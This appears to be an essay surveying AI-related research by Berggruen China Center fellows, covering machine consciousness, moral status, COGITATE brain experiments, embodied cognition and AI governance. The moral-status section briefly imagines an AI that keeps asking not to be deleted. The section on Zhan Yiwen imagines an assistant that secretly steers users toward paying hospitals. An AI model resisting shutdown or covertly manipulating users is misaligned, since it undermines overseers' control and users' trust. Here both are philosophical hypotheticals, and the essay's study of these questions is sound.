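In *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an article about AI ethics, Chen offers a related explanation for why machines excel at some tasks and fail at others that look easier. He argues that existing AI works where the situation is "closed". The clearest case is Go, where the program AlphaGo Zero chose among 362 possible moves, one for each point on the board and one for passing, and could practice against itself because the rules never changed. It learned without human games, but people had supplied the rules and the closed world. Chen concludes that AI does not owe its impressive abilities entirely to learning on its own.

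A home is not closed in this way, because children leave toys on the stairs and old people change their minds. Rong-Cha can be seen as closing one small part of the home by finding a range within which a single action always works.

Chen's condition has become less accurate as a limit on what AI can do. He wrote before ChatGPT, and language models now handle many requests that no designer listed in advance. The condition is more useful as a rule about when to trust AI. A developer can test a Go program on the same kind of game that it will play later, but no test covers everything that people may ask of a general-purpose assistant.

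### Innovation for public justice

For his fellowship, Chen planned to study how technology could advance alongside what he calls Gong-Yi (公义, "public justice") innovation. According to the Berggruen Institute's *Xiaoping Chen*, he drew the concept from the *dao* ("way") of Daoism, the *ren* ("humaneness") of Confucianism and the Greek idea of justice. He presented the concept in his 2021 article and at the Hangzhou forum, apparently before he became a fellow.

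Chen starts from the economist Joseph Schumpeter's description of innovation as entrepreneurs combining resources in new ways for the market. He accepts that this system is efficient, satisfies users and brings in tax revenue. But he says it neglects needs that are not profitable enough to meet, mainly citing care for the elderly. He also blames it for widening the digital divide and hardening class differences, and thinks it causes more ethical problems than the technology does.

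He thinks ethical rules for AI cannot fix this. A company could make a care robot that is safe, private and fair, and sell it only to rich families. It would have followed every principle on the usual lists, but most frail old people would still have no help. Rules can improve the products that companies decide to make, but a rule against doing harm doesn't give anyone a reason to make products that people need but companies aren't making.

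Chen proposes combining market and non-market resources justly. He cites a study of software projects run by communities of programmers, where volunteers write code that companies also use. In a similar arrangement for elderly care, engineers might publish robot designs, companies might build and repair the robots, and local governments might pay for families who cannot afford them.

Many countries already do something similar with public insurance, subsidies and charities, so it is unclear what Gong-Yi adds to an ordinary welfare state. Chen would probably reply that welfare spending pays for care without changing what inventors work on. That is a real difference, but companies use profit to decide what to make and when to give up. Chen would need a substitute for it, and someone would have to decide which needs come first.

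The three traditions do not settle that question, because they suggest different answers. Confucian humaneness begins with affection within the family, which suggests helping children to look after their own parents. Greek justice, at least in Aristotle, is about giving people what they are due, which fits better with a public right to care. Many Daoist writers distrust grand plans for improving society. Chen's project description names all three without explaining how to reconcile them.

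Another of his claims is hard to accept. At the Hangzhou forum he said that technological research is value-neutral and only applications raise questions of value, so regulators should treat the two separately. In his example, studying a learning algorithm is research, while a trained network that serves users is an application. But a laboratory can train a dangerous model without selling it, and his complaint about elderly care implies that the choice of what to research matters morally.

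### How the brain understands a machine

Ge Jianqiao, a brain scientist at Peking University, wanted to find out how the human brain understands AI, how new forms of intelligence affect the brain, and how it might adapt to a "hybrid" society of people and machines, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Jianqiao Ge*.

The project grew out of a study she published with the psychologist Han Shihui in 2008, thirteen years before the fellowship. They used functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of brain activity, to scan volunteers as they worked out how a person or a computer had reasoned. If the brain processed all reasoning the same way, the two tasks should have produced similar activity.

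When the volunteers thought about a person's reasoning, activity rose in the precuneus, a region toward the back of the brain, and fell in part of the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. The two regions also became more closely coordinated. None of this happened when they thought about a computer. Ge and Han interpreted this to mean that people understand another person by taking that person's point of view and setting aside their own, and do not do this for a machine.

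The scans do not prove that participants were taking another person's perspective, because the precuneus is also active in memory and visual imagery. The Berggruen Institute says in English that Ge was among the first to "confirm" that the brain uses different strategies for the two kinds of intelligence. In Chinese, it says she was the first to propose this (率先提出), which better describes what a single study can do.

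The finding also reflects how people saw computers in 2008. The volunteers probably thought computers just followed fixed rules, so they had no point of view to imagine. Someone who discusses family problems with a chatbot every evening may think about it differently. Repeating the experiment with such people would show whether the brain responds to what a machine is or to what its user believes about it.

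### Minds, bodies and implants

Liu Xiaoli, a philosopher at Renmin University, worked on embodied cognition, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Berggruen China Center 2021 Annual Report*. Embodied cognition is the view that thinking depends on having a body and is not just computation in the brain. Chen Xiaoping's soft gripper is a simple illustration, since its fingers solve a problem that a stiff-handed robot would have to solve by calculation.

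The modest version of the view is that bodies shape how people think, which few philosophers would deny. The bolder version is that nothing can think without a body. Language models challenge this claim because they reason well about many subjects and have no body. Its defenders can reply that the models learned from text by people with bodies, and so use the results of embodied thinking. This reply preserves the theory but weakens it, because it concedes that a system can use those results without a body of its own.

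Liu had written about these problems long before the fellowship, in *Challenges of Cognitive Science to Contemporary Philosophy* and *Philosophical Issues in the Frontiers of Cognitive Science*. She also edited *Symphony of Mind and Machine*. In 2003 she co-founded an annual workshop on mind and machine for philosophers and researchers from other fields. It had met 18 times by 2021.

Chen Haidan of Peking University studied the social effects of brain–computer interfaces in China. These devices pick up electrical signals from the brain and turn them into data or commands. Some are implants that could let a paralyzed person move a cursor, and others are worn as headbands. In 2019, a primary school in Zhejiang province had pupils wear headbands that were supposed to measure their attention, and local officials stopped the practice after a public outcry. A ten-year-old has little freedom to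 refuse a teacher, unlike a paralyzed adult who can weigh the risks and benefits of surgery.

She had earlier researched the ethics and governance of genetics, stem cells and biobanks, which store human samples for research. She had published in *Social Science & Medicine* and *Bioethics*. Biobank donors agree to give a sample before anyone knows everything that scientists will be able to learn from it. Brain data raises the same problem, because a recording made to control a cursor might one day reveal an illness or a mood.

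The other two fellows of 2021 worked on subjects further from AI. Li Chenjian, a neurologist, examined the philosophy and ethics of gene editing. Zhang Xianglong was interested in how literary culture and technology influence each other, and his project covered science fiction and the philosophy of the family.

### A quieter period for AI

Neither of the two known fellows for 2022–2023 appears to have worked on AI. According to the Berggruen Institute, Lu Xiaoyu, a scholar of international relations, proposed to study how people can live together in a disordered world, including the idea of peace between species. Chen Xia specializes in Daoism. Zhao Jingyi, who joined for 2024–2025, compares ancient Greek and Chinese thought.

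The Center's own program had moved in the same direction. The Berggruen Institute reported that in 2022 the Center started a lecture series on the nature of life and held a workshop on symbiosis in biology and *gongsheng* (co-becoming), the East Asian idea that beings exist and develop only through one another. The Center also continued to work on technology, beginning a project on the metaverse and publishing a Chinese translation of a book on robot ethics.

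Fewer fellows therefore seem to have been working on AI just when ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made it a subject of everyday conversation. The evidence is thin, though, because the lists of fellows for these years are incomplete and could easily be missing someone who worked on AI.

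## Fellows since 2025: machine consciousness, human agency and AI governance

AI returned to the center of the fellowship in 2025. Three of the four fellows for 2025–2026 proposed work on intelligence in machines or brains. The fourth, Lü Zhi, is a conservation biologist known for fieldwork on giant pandas and snow leopards. According to the Berggruen Institute, she planned to study why people and nature coexist in some settings and to bring this experience to the Center's discussions of *gongsheng*. All six fellows for 2026–2027 work at least partly on AI or closely related subjects.

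The Center also worked on consciousness that year. The Berggruen Institute reported a new project on how different cultures understand it, as well as an international essay competition on the theme. The Center also appointed a fellow who thinks people should stop using the word "consciousness", at least when they talk about AI.

### The case against the word "consciousness"

Herman Cappelen, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, is a leading figure in conceptual engineering, the branch of philosophy that assesses concepts and proposes to repair, replace or abandon defective ones. Most people who write about machine consciousness ask whether an artificial system could have experiences, so that there is something it is like to be that system. Cappelen (2026), in *After "Consciousness"*, gives four reasons to drop the question:

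1. The concept may be defective. Attempts to introduce it fail, disputes about it are often merely verbal, and it may reflect the outlook of one culture.
2. There may be no such property. Illusionists think that experience, as philosophers usually describe it, does not exist and only seems to.
3. The word doesn't settle what matters. People can ask whether an AI deceives, suffers or deserves trust without first agreeing on what "consciousness" refers to.
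4. Science has outgrown it. Researchers can study how a brain broadcasts information or monitors its own states, whether or not anyone calls the result consciousness.

Cappelen thinks readers who give some credence to even one of these should try doing without the word and see what happens. Asking for so little certainty makes the argument easy to accept but limits what it can prove. A philosopher could raise similar doubts about "knowledge" or "justice", so a modest chance that a concept is defective justifies an experiment and little more. To abandon the word for good, people would need to find that they understood AI better without it.

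Cappelen suggests several replacements. Scientists could keep the technical terms of their own theories, and philosophers could ask directly about a machine's goals, intentions and use of language. They could also invent concepts for features of AI that have no human counterpart, or borrow from Buddhist, Confucian and other traditions. He warns that some of the borrowed concepts may be just as bad.

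Cappelen had already tried describing AI in familiar mental terms in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), where he and Dever defend the view that ChatGPT is a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" (quoted in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, 2026). They begin with simple observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France. Understanding a question normally goes together with having beliefs, intentions and other mental states, so they conclude that ChatGPT has those too.

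Skeptics usually reply that ChatGPT lacks something a mind needs, such as a body. Cappelen and Dever can deny that it lacks the thing or that minds need it. They can also reverse the skeptic's argument and say that, since ChatGPT plainly understands, it must have whatever understanding requires. This works only for people who already accept that ChatGPT understands. Someone who thinks it merely seems to understand will still conclude that it doesn't, because it lacks something understanding requires.

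Cappelen defended the book at a workshop at the Center in April 2025, before his fellowship. The program in the AI & Humanity Lab's *Workshop on Philosophy and AI* lists replies by two former fellows, Sebastian Sunday Grève and Lu Qiaoying. Lu's title, "AI Intention Is Unobservable", addresses the disputed first step. Another participant, Mei Jianhua of Shanxi University, had been a fellow in 2022–2023 and works on the philosophy of mind and AI, so the Center had some AI research even in its quieter years.

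The four organizers of that workshop were Cappelen, Lu, Sunday Grève and Zhan Yiwen, who became a fellow in 2026. The Center had worked with Cappelen and Zhan before it appointed them. This is unsurprising in a small field, but it suggests that taking part in the Center's events is a good way for an applicant to become known there.

During the fellowship, Cappelen carried out at least part of his plan. His laboratory and the Center held a two-day workshop in Hong Kong in January 2026, and he and John Hawthorne invited papers for a special issue of the journal *Inquiry*. In the call, Inquiry's *After "Consciousness"* (2026), they ask whether to abandon the word, "quarantine" it or "deflate" it, so authors could argue for something milder than Cappelen's proposal. He had also promised to bring in AI researchers and engineers, but nearly all the speakers listed in the AI & Humanity Lab's *After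 'Consciousness' Workshop* were philosophers.

### Moral status without consciousness

The main objection is that the word "consciousness", however badly people use it, may name what makes a being matter morally. If a machine behaved exactly like a person in pain but felt nothing, kicking it would damage it, but nobody would suffer. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers argues that only beings with the capacity for consciousness matter for their own sake, although he doesn't think they need to be capable of pleasure or pain. If he is right, we can't determine who can be wronged without asking about consciousness.

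Cappelen replies that we can investigate whether an AI has preferences, goals or moral status "independently of the consciousness question". Simon Goldstein, a colleague of his who joined a panel at the January workshop, and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini make an argument that would help him. In *AI Wellbeing* (2025), they deny that a being must be conscious for its life to go well or badly. They point out that many philosophers think a person's welfare can change without any change in experience. For example, a woman whose husband secretly despises her may be worse off even if she never finds out. They ask why, if welfare can change in this way, a being must have experiences to have any welfare at all.

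An obvious objection is that the deceived woman is conscious, and the deception may harm her only because she is someone with a life of her own. The example shows that not every harm is a feeling, but it doesn't show that a being with no feelings can be harmed.

Shepherd is more cautious. In *Non-human moral status*, he argues that the link between consciousness and moral status is too uncertain to guide policy, so governments should take seriously the possibility that other mental features are enough for moral status. In the survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), some experts were confident that welfare requires experience, while others thought an artificial system could have welfare without it.

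All of this supports Cappelen's conclusion about moral status more than his proposal about language. Imagine a company wants to delete an AI that has stable goals and consistently asks to keep running. The company could establish those facts without using the word "consciousness", but it would still need to know whether deleting the AI wrongs anyone. Chalmers and Goldstein disagree on that because they disagree about how important experience is. Cappelen could describe their disagreement in other words, but he would still have to address it. The same goes for his own question of whether an AI can suffer, since most people understand suffering as something that feels bad.

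### Luo Huan and the COGITATE experiments

According to the Berggruen Institute, Luo Huan, a cognitive neuroscientist at Peking University, plans to spend 2026–2027 studying consciousness from the perspective of "bounded cognition" and exploring a biologically grounded framework for evaluating it in machines. Human cognition is bounded in that people can keep only a few things in mind at once and must constantly select among them. A language model can process a whole book at once, so a framework based on human limits might weigh against the model being conscious. Luo has only just begun this work and may not reach that conclusion.

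The best-known method starts from theories instead. Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) took several scientific theories of consciousness, worked out what each would require of a computer system, and checked AI systems for these "indicator properties". A shorter paper followed in 2025. Its co-author Colin Klein explains in *New work* (2025) that the method uses several indicators because scientists don't agree on a theory. A system can therefore satisfy one theory's indicators and fail another's, and the method provides no way to decide which result to believe.

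COGITATE, an international project in which Luo's laboratory is one of six participating worldwide, tries to narrow down the theories. It is an "adversarial collaboration", in which supporters of rival theories agree beforehand on what each predicts and let other researchers run the experiments. It tested two theories:

- **Global neuronal workspace theory** holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely. The prefrontal cortex has a central part in the broadcast.
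- **Integrated information theory** holds that consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a system affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. Its supporters expect the most important network to be toward the back of the brain.

Workspace theory implies that a machine could be conscious if it broadcasts information in the right way. But supporters of integrated information theory generally think an ordinary digital computer could not be conscious, whatever program it runs, because its circuits are connected in the wrong way.

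The COGITATE Consortium published its main results in *Nature* in 2025. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown clearly for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and pressed a button when they saw particular targets. The researchers recorded brain activity with functional MRI, magnetic sensors outside the head and, in some patients, electrodes already implanted inside the skull for medical reasons. Varying how long each image appeared let the researchers see which brain activity lasted as long as the image.

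| Question | Workspace theory predicted | Integrated information theory predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is information about the picture? | Prefrontal cortex as well as visual areas | The back of the brain is enough | Frontal areas carried the picture's category but little about details such as its orientation |
| When are the key areas active? | In bursts when the picture appears and disappears | For as long as the picture is visible | Some areas at the back stayed active throughout; the frontal burst at the end was mostly missing |
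| Which areas synchronize? | Frontal and visual areas, briefly | Areas at the back, throughout | Some synchronization between frontal and visual areas, but no lasting synchronization at the back |

The results challenged both theories. The missing burst was a serious problem for workspace theory, although its defenders can reply that participants may not have paid attention when a picture vanished. The lack of lasting synchronization was a worse problem for integrated information theory because, according to the theory, connections within the network make experience possible.

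These results give Luo no settled theory to apply to machines. The experiment also used pictures that everyone could see, so it tested how the brain represents what people are conscious of. It did not test what separates a conscious system from an unconscious one, which is the question that matters for AI.

COGITATE is nevertheless a good test of Cappelen's proposal that each group of scientists study its own mechanisms and stop competing for the label. The two groups could test their theories against each other only because both claimed to explain the same thing. Cappelen might answer that "seeing a picture" would have identified that thing well enough, and for this experiment he may be right. Finding a substitute for the label is harder in the case of machines, because people disagree about whether a camera connected to a computer sees anything.

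Lu Qiaoying raised a more basic worry about tests at a May 2026 workshop, described in the Berggruen Institute's *"Non-Human Intelligence" Workshop*. She argued that even if a robotic bat behaved just like a real one, no test of behavior or ability could establish that it had a bat's experiences, because training can reproduce the outward signs without the experiences. Lu wants researchers to ask how an inner perspective that separates self from surroundings evolved, possibly long before complex thought. This fits Luo's interest in biology, but it doesn't remove the difficulty, because a biologist who explains how a bat's nervous system evolved still has only facts that an outsider can observe.

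### Octopuses, spiders and a simulated worm

Liang Xitong, the Peking University neuroscientist who hosted that workshop, studies octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. Their last common ancestor with humans lived more than 500 million years ago and had at most a very simple brain, so the two lineages evolved large brains independently. An octopus has about 500 million neurons, most of them in its arms. Features that these animals share with humans may be ones that intelligence generally needs, while differences show that the same function can be achieved in another way.

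Before the fellowship, Liang studied how cuttlefish camouflage themselves. For a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Theodosia Woo, Liang and colleagues filmed tens of thousands of color cells in the animals' skin as the background changed. The cuttlefish reached a matching pattern by a winding route, pausing and changing again, which suggests that they were repeatedly correcting their appearance. The researchers could see this process because each color cell visibly responds to signals from the brain.

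For the fellowship, Liang proposed to explore "alternative paths towards intelligence", and the workshop was one result. Li Daiqin described jumping spiders that pluck webs to imitate trapped prey and adjust their plucking by trial and error. Gong Neng argued that animals may learn through training to recognize themselves in a mirror. This raises the same problem as Zeng Yi's mirror test for robots, because a trained animal may have learned only how to pass the test.

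Wang Liyuan drew on fruit flies to address a more practical problem. AI systems tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. A fly's memory circuits protect some connections and actively weaken others, and Wang's team built the same balance into artificial networks. The method is useful even if the networks don't resemble a fly in any other way.

Ma Lei, who works on biomedical computing at Peking University, aims to build computer models of cells, organs and eventually whole organisms. His fellowship project, "The Computing Brain: from Simulation to Understanding", was a program of public discussions and science communication about what brain simulation can teach us about intelligence, including whether a simulation could be conscious.

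In 2024, before the fellowship, Ma and colleagues published a model of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimeter long with 302 neurons. They modeled 136 of the neurons in detail and connected them to a simulated body in fluid. The simulated worm moved toward food in a zigzag, much as real ones do. The researchers could then change a set of connections between neurons and see how the movement changed, which is much harder to do in a living animal.

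But they had adjusted the strengths of the connections until the model's activity resembled recordings from real worms. Other settings might have matched the recordings equally well, so the resemblance alone doesn't show that the model works the way the worm does. A simulation with more parts has more settings to adjust, and a human brain has about 86 billion neurons.

### Tao Letian and the observer inside the system

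Tao Letian, also known as Louis Tao, is a computational neuroscientist at Peking University who turns detailed models of brain circuits into simpler mathematics. During his fellowship he hopes to write a short history of cognitive science organized around the homunculus, or "little man". People invoke a homunculus when they explain an ability by assuming that something inside the system already has it. For example, if someone explains vision by saying that the brain forms a picture and some inner part looks at it, they still have to explain how that part sees.

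It is easy to make the same mistake about chatbots. A common answer to how a language model knows what "it" refers to in "The cup fell off the table because it was wobbly" is that the model "pays attention to the relevant words". This only restates the question, because something has to determine which words are relevant. The model calculates a score for each earlier word by multiplying lists of numbers, using values set by training. This description doesn't need a little man, but saying that training found those billions of values doesn't explain how they pick out the table.

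Tao wants to know when models, metaphors and AI clarify thinking and when they move the difficulty into "unexamined mechanisms, fitted parameters, or technical language". He doesn't reject them, but his warning applies to Ma's worm as well as to chatbots.

The objection to inner agents can go too far, however. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that they are acceptable in an explanation if each is simpler than the whole. A researcher can divide vision into parts that detect edges, then divide those into parts that only compare brightness, and continue until a machine could obviously do the work of each part. Tao's history will be most useful if it helps readers tell this kind of explanation from one whose parts never get simpler.

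### Zhan Yiwen on changing one's mind about what matters

Zhan Yiwen, a philosopher who recently moved from Beijing Normal University to Peking University, is more concerned with how AI affects its users. He studies what he calls "vision", a person's idea of what is worth pursuing. He describes it as a middle level of human agency, presumably between general values and particular plans. For example, a medical student may value helping people and plan to pass an exam next month, and her vision might be to run a clinic in her home village.

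An AI assistant can help with her plan without changing her vision, for example by drawing up a study timetable. But if she asks what to do after graduating, it may point out that a city hospital would pay twice as much, and over several conversations she may lose interest in the village. Zhan asks how people can protect and expand their ability to form, sustain and revise visions as AI takes a larger part in their planning.

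People have always formed their ambitions with help from parents, teachers and friends, and the student may be right to change her mind, so keeping AI out of such decisions would be a poor answer. AI differs partly in scale, because one company's assistant can nudge millions of people in the same direction. She may also find it harder to learn why an assistant made a suggestion. One possible test is whether she would still accept the change if she knew how the advice had come about. This would catch an assistant that secretly favored hospitals that paid for recommendations, but not one that sincerely gave everyone the same conventional advice.

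Zhan's second project is about what philosophy and the humanities can contribute to AI companies, and how universities should change their teaching in response. Before his appointment, he spoke at the April 2025 workshop about AI that can monitor its own thinking, and was the commentator at *Neither Human nor Machine*, a Center talk on whether AI fits either category.

### Fu Xinyi and Consciousness-Only

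Fu Xinyi, a scholar of Buddhism at Fudan University in Shanghai, plans to explore how the doctrine of Consciousness-Only and its account of language and thought could provide a framework for the age of AI. The doctrine comes from Yogācāra, a school of Indian Buddhism. Xuanzang, a Chinese monk who traveled to India in the seventh century, made it influential in China, and Fu has written a critical biography of him.

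According to the doctrine, the things people take to be outside the mind are appearances within consciousness. A "storehouse consciousness" beneath ordinary awareness holds "seeds" left by past actions and experiences. The seeds ripen into new experiences, which plant more seeds. Another layer of the mind mistakes this changing process for a permanent self.

Language models resemble the mind described in Yogācāra in two ways, but the resemblance can't show that they have experiences. Training on human writing leaves traces in a model's numbers, which shape the text it produces, and some of that text ends up in the training data for later models. A chatbot also uses the word "I", although its developers can point to no separate self inside it. Yogācāra describes a stream of experience from the start, so treating the numbers as seeds in the Buddhist sense would already assume that the model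 has experiences.

Fu may find the doctrine more useful for thinking about language. Yogācāra writers held that names lead people to divide the world into fixed, independent things that aren't really there. A system trained mainly on text could pick up these divisions along with the words. Researchers could look for evidence of this without settling whether the system is conscious.

The doctrine's English name also illustrates Cappelen's warning about borrowed concepts. "Consciousness" here translates the Sanskrit *vijñāna*, in Chinese *shi* (识), which covers several kinds of mental activity, including the storehouse that people are normally unaware of. English-speaking readers who took it to mean "what an experience is like" would misunderstand the doctrine.

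### Tang Hao and Cao Jianfeng

The institute's announcement lists research interests but no project for the other two fellows of 2026–2027. Tang Hao, a computer scientist at Peking University, directs a laboratory for embodied intelligence (AI that acts through a body such as a robot) and generative intelligence (AI that produces images or other material). He is also interested in world models, which predict how surroundings will change. With a good world model, a robot could compare the likely results of pushing or lifting a cup before touching it.

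Some of Tang's earlier work deals with a simpler version of the problem. In 2019 he and colleagues presented a system that generated a street-level image of a place from an aerial photograph and a rough layout of the desired view. The system had to represent something about how a scene looks from another viewpoint. It could also add a convincing doorway where none existed, an error that matters little in a picture but a great deal to a robot that needs to find an exit.

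Errors also accumulate. If a world model predicts each step correctly 95 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, it will predict all 20 steps of a plan correctly only about 36 percent of the time. Robots can reduce the problem by looking again after every few steps, or by tolerating small errors, as Chen Xiaoping's soft gripper does.

Cao Jianfeng, a lawyer at Shenzhen University, works on AI safety and governance, technology ethics and intellectual property. In 2023, the year China issued its first rules for public generative AI services, he published an article in a Shanghai law journal on how to govern systems like ChatGPT and make them trustworthy. He also serves on the AI ethics and governance committee of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence.

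From 2015 to 2026, Cao was a researcher at the Tencent Research Institute, part of one of China's largest technology companies, where he led more than a dozen reports on the internet and AI. This experience should help him judge which rules a developer could follow. It also gives readers a reason to check whether his proposals would impose any requirements on companies like Tencent, such as letting outsiders test a model before its release or reporting serious failures.
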